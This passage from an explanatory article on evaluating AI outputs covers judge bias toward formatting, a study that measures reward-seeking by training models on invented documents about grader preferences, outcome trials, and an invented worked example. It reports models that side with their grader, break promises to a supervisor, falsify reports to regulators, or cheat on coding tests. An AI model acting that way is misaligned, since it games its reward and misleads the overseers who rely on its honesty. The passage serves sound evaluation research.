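Su concludes that GPT-4o is biased toward structured answers, and that the exploiting model gained little from restyling because it had already found the style the judge scored highest. Three of that model's four results fit this explanation, but it gained 10 points on SimpleQA, about as much as the other models did. The losses are also small, at most eight questions out of 150.

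A bigger problem is that Su reports no check that the restyled answers kept their content. A restyling model may be able to produce the right answer and add it while editing the text. That would also explain why most of the models gained more from the second restyler, if it could answer more of the questions. Su could have tested this by searching the restyled answers for the correct ones, or avoided the problem by adding headings with a simple script instead of a language model. The case for exploitation is still strong because it rests on the gap between 31.3% and 6.7%, which did not involve restyling, but the claim that format alone misled the judge is less secure.

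The researchers later switched to a five-line prompt that asks only whether the two answers mean the same thing, and they haven't seen the problem since. That is encouraging but not conclusive, because the original prompt failed in only one run of 16. If each run had a 1 in 16 chance of failing, 16 more runs would all succeed about 36% of the time.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

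Unlike Su's test, which changed the answers, another kind of test changes the model to find out whether it has learned to seek a high score from its grader. This is hard to detect because a model seeking a high score from an accurate grader behaves just like one trying to help the user. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* by teaching models that the grader rewards one thing and the user or developer wants another. The longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives the details.

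Telling a model about the conflict in its prompt doesn't work well, because it may recognize a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The researchers instead trained models on invented articles, memos and transcripts that presented the preferences as facts:

1. Pick a choice with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks in Python code.
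2. Write about 4,600 documents in which the grader prefers one option, and as many in which another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
3. Train one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on a set with the preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies ordinary coding tasks and count how often each uses the first option.

If *f* is that option, *G* the grader and *D* the other party, the measure is

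$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the opposing party's. An opposing party is necessary because, in early trials without one, models treated the preference they had read about as shared by everyone, so following the grader could also have been a way to serve the user.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers blame weak training, but the result also shows that the method can miss a real preference. Another check used a version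 of the same model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on coding tests. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

The main experiment used four versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved during a training run that included no safety training. Each version was retrained 36 times, once for each combination of three coding choices, six pairs of parties and two directions. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the later versions sided with the grader more than the early one did. The gaps for pairs that didn't include the grader changed much less. This makes it less likely that the later versions had simply learned the documents better, since that should have widened every gap.

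The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the task only by using it. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They broke the promise this often:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
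|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each figure comes from about 300 attempts, so chance can't explain the difference between the gaps. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar pattern. Learning that the grader rewards finishing barely changed the late version's rate, while learning that the grader rewards honesty cut it sharply. One explanation is that the late version already assumed that graders reward finishing.

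These results come from one training run and mostly short tasks, and the new documents may have changed the models in other ways. A small gap is also hard to interpret, because a model may not recall the documents while working. The test requires retraining the model, so outsiders can't run it on a closed one.

A large gap shows that a model's good behavior under grading may not continue when the model predicts that its output won't be graded or will be graded on different criteria. It doesn't show that a particular answer is bad, because a model that follows its grader can do excellent work when the grader is accurate.

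### Results of using the output

The final check is whether the output does its job. Researchers randomly assign people to use either the system's output or the human one, then measure how well they do. They can ask readers of a summary questions about the article, or have people try to assemble a product using a translated manual. Zhang and colleagues recommend tying summaries to real uses because judges have less room for personal taste when the reader's needs are clear.

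Such studies need many people. Detecting a rise from 70% to 75% in the share of readers who answer correctly takes about 1,250 readers in each group. A study can also miss a real difference if skilled users correct a poor output before it does harm. Clicks and reading time are easier to measure, but developers can optimize for those too, which brings back the original problem.

Sometimes only results can settle the matter. The AI-written research ideas looked better than the human ones until people carried out the experiments.

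### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company trains a model to answer customers' questions about household appliances. The company's reward model scores the model's answer above the stored human answer on 140 of 200 sampled questions. The company wants to announce that its model beats human experts 70% of the time.

It runs three checks, starting with the cheapest:

1. Style edit, about 3 hours. A language model rewrites the human answers in the trained model's layout, and a technician spends a minute on each to confirm that the instructions haven't changed. The reward model then grades the pairs again.
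2. Audit of the references, about 10 hours. The technician spends three minutes comparing each human answer with the product manual. Fifty turn out to be faulty and 150 are sound.
3. Blind comparison, about 50 hours. Three other technicians spend five minutes on each pair, with the layouts matched, and the majority decides.

The trained model wins this often:

| Who graded | Against 50 faulty answers | Against 150 sound answers | Total out of 200 |
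|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, original layout | 46 | 94 | 140 (70%) |
| Reward model, matched layout | 42 | 78 | 120 (60%) |
| Technicians, matched layout | 45 | 57 | 102 (51%) |

After the style edit, the model's win rate falls to 60%, so half of its lead over an even split came from layout. The audit shows that most of the remaining lead comes from faulty references. When the reference answers are sound, the reward model prefers the trained model's answers only 52% of the time, which is too close to 50% to count as a win.

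The technicians' choices weaken the claim further. They choose the model's answer over a sound human answer only 38% of the time, with a margin of error of about 8 points, but over a faulty one nearly every time. The company can say that its model does about as well as its current stored answers, a quarter of which are faulty, but not that it beats a competent technician.

Running the cheap checks first also improves the expensive one. Without the style edit, the company might not have matched the layouts, and the technicians could have guessed which answers came from the model. Their 51% would also have looked like parity with experts if the company hadn't run the audit.

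When the trained model is compared with sound answers, the reward model still rates it 14 points higher than the technicians do. The company could check whether training caused that gap by repeating the blind comparison with a version saved before training, which would take another 50 hours. A gap of the same size would mean the reward model was biased from the start, while a much smaller one would mean training exploited the reward model's errors. A fresh human baseline would take 100 hours, 50 to write 200 new answers at 15 minutes each and 50 to judge them. A trial with real customers would come last because it could take months.
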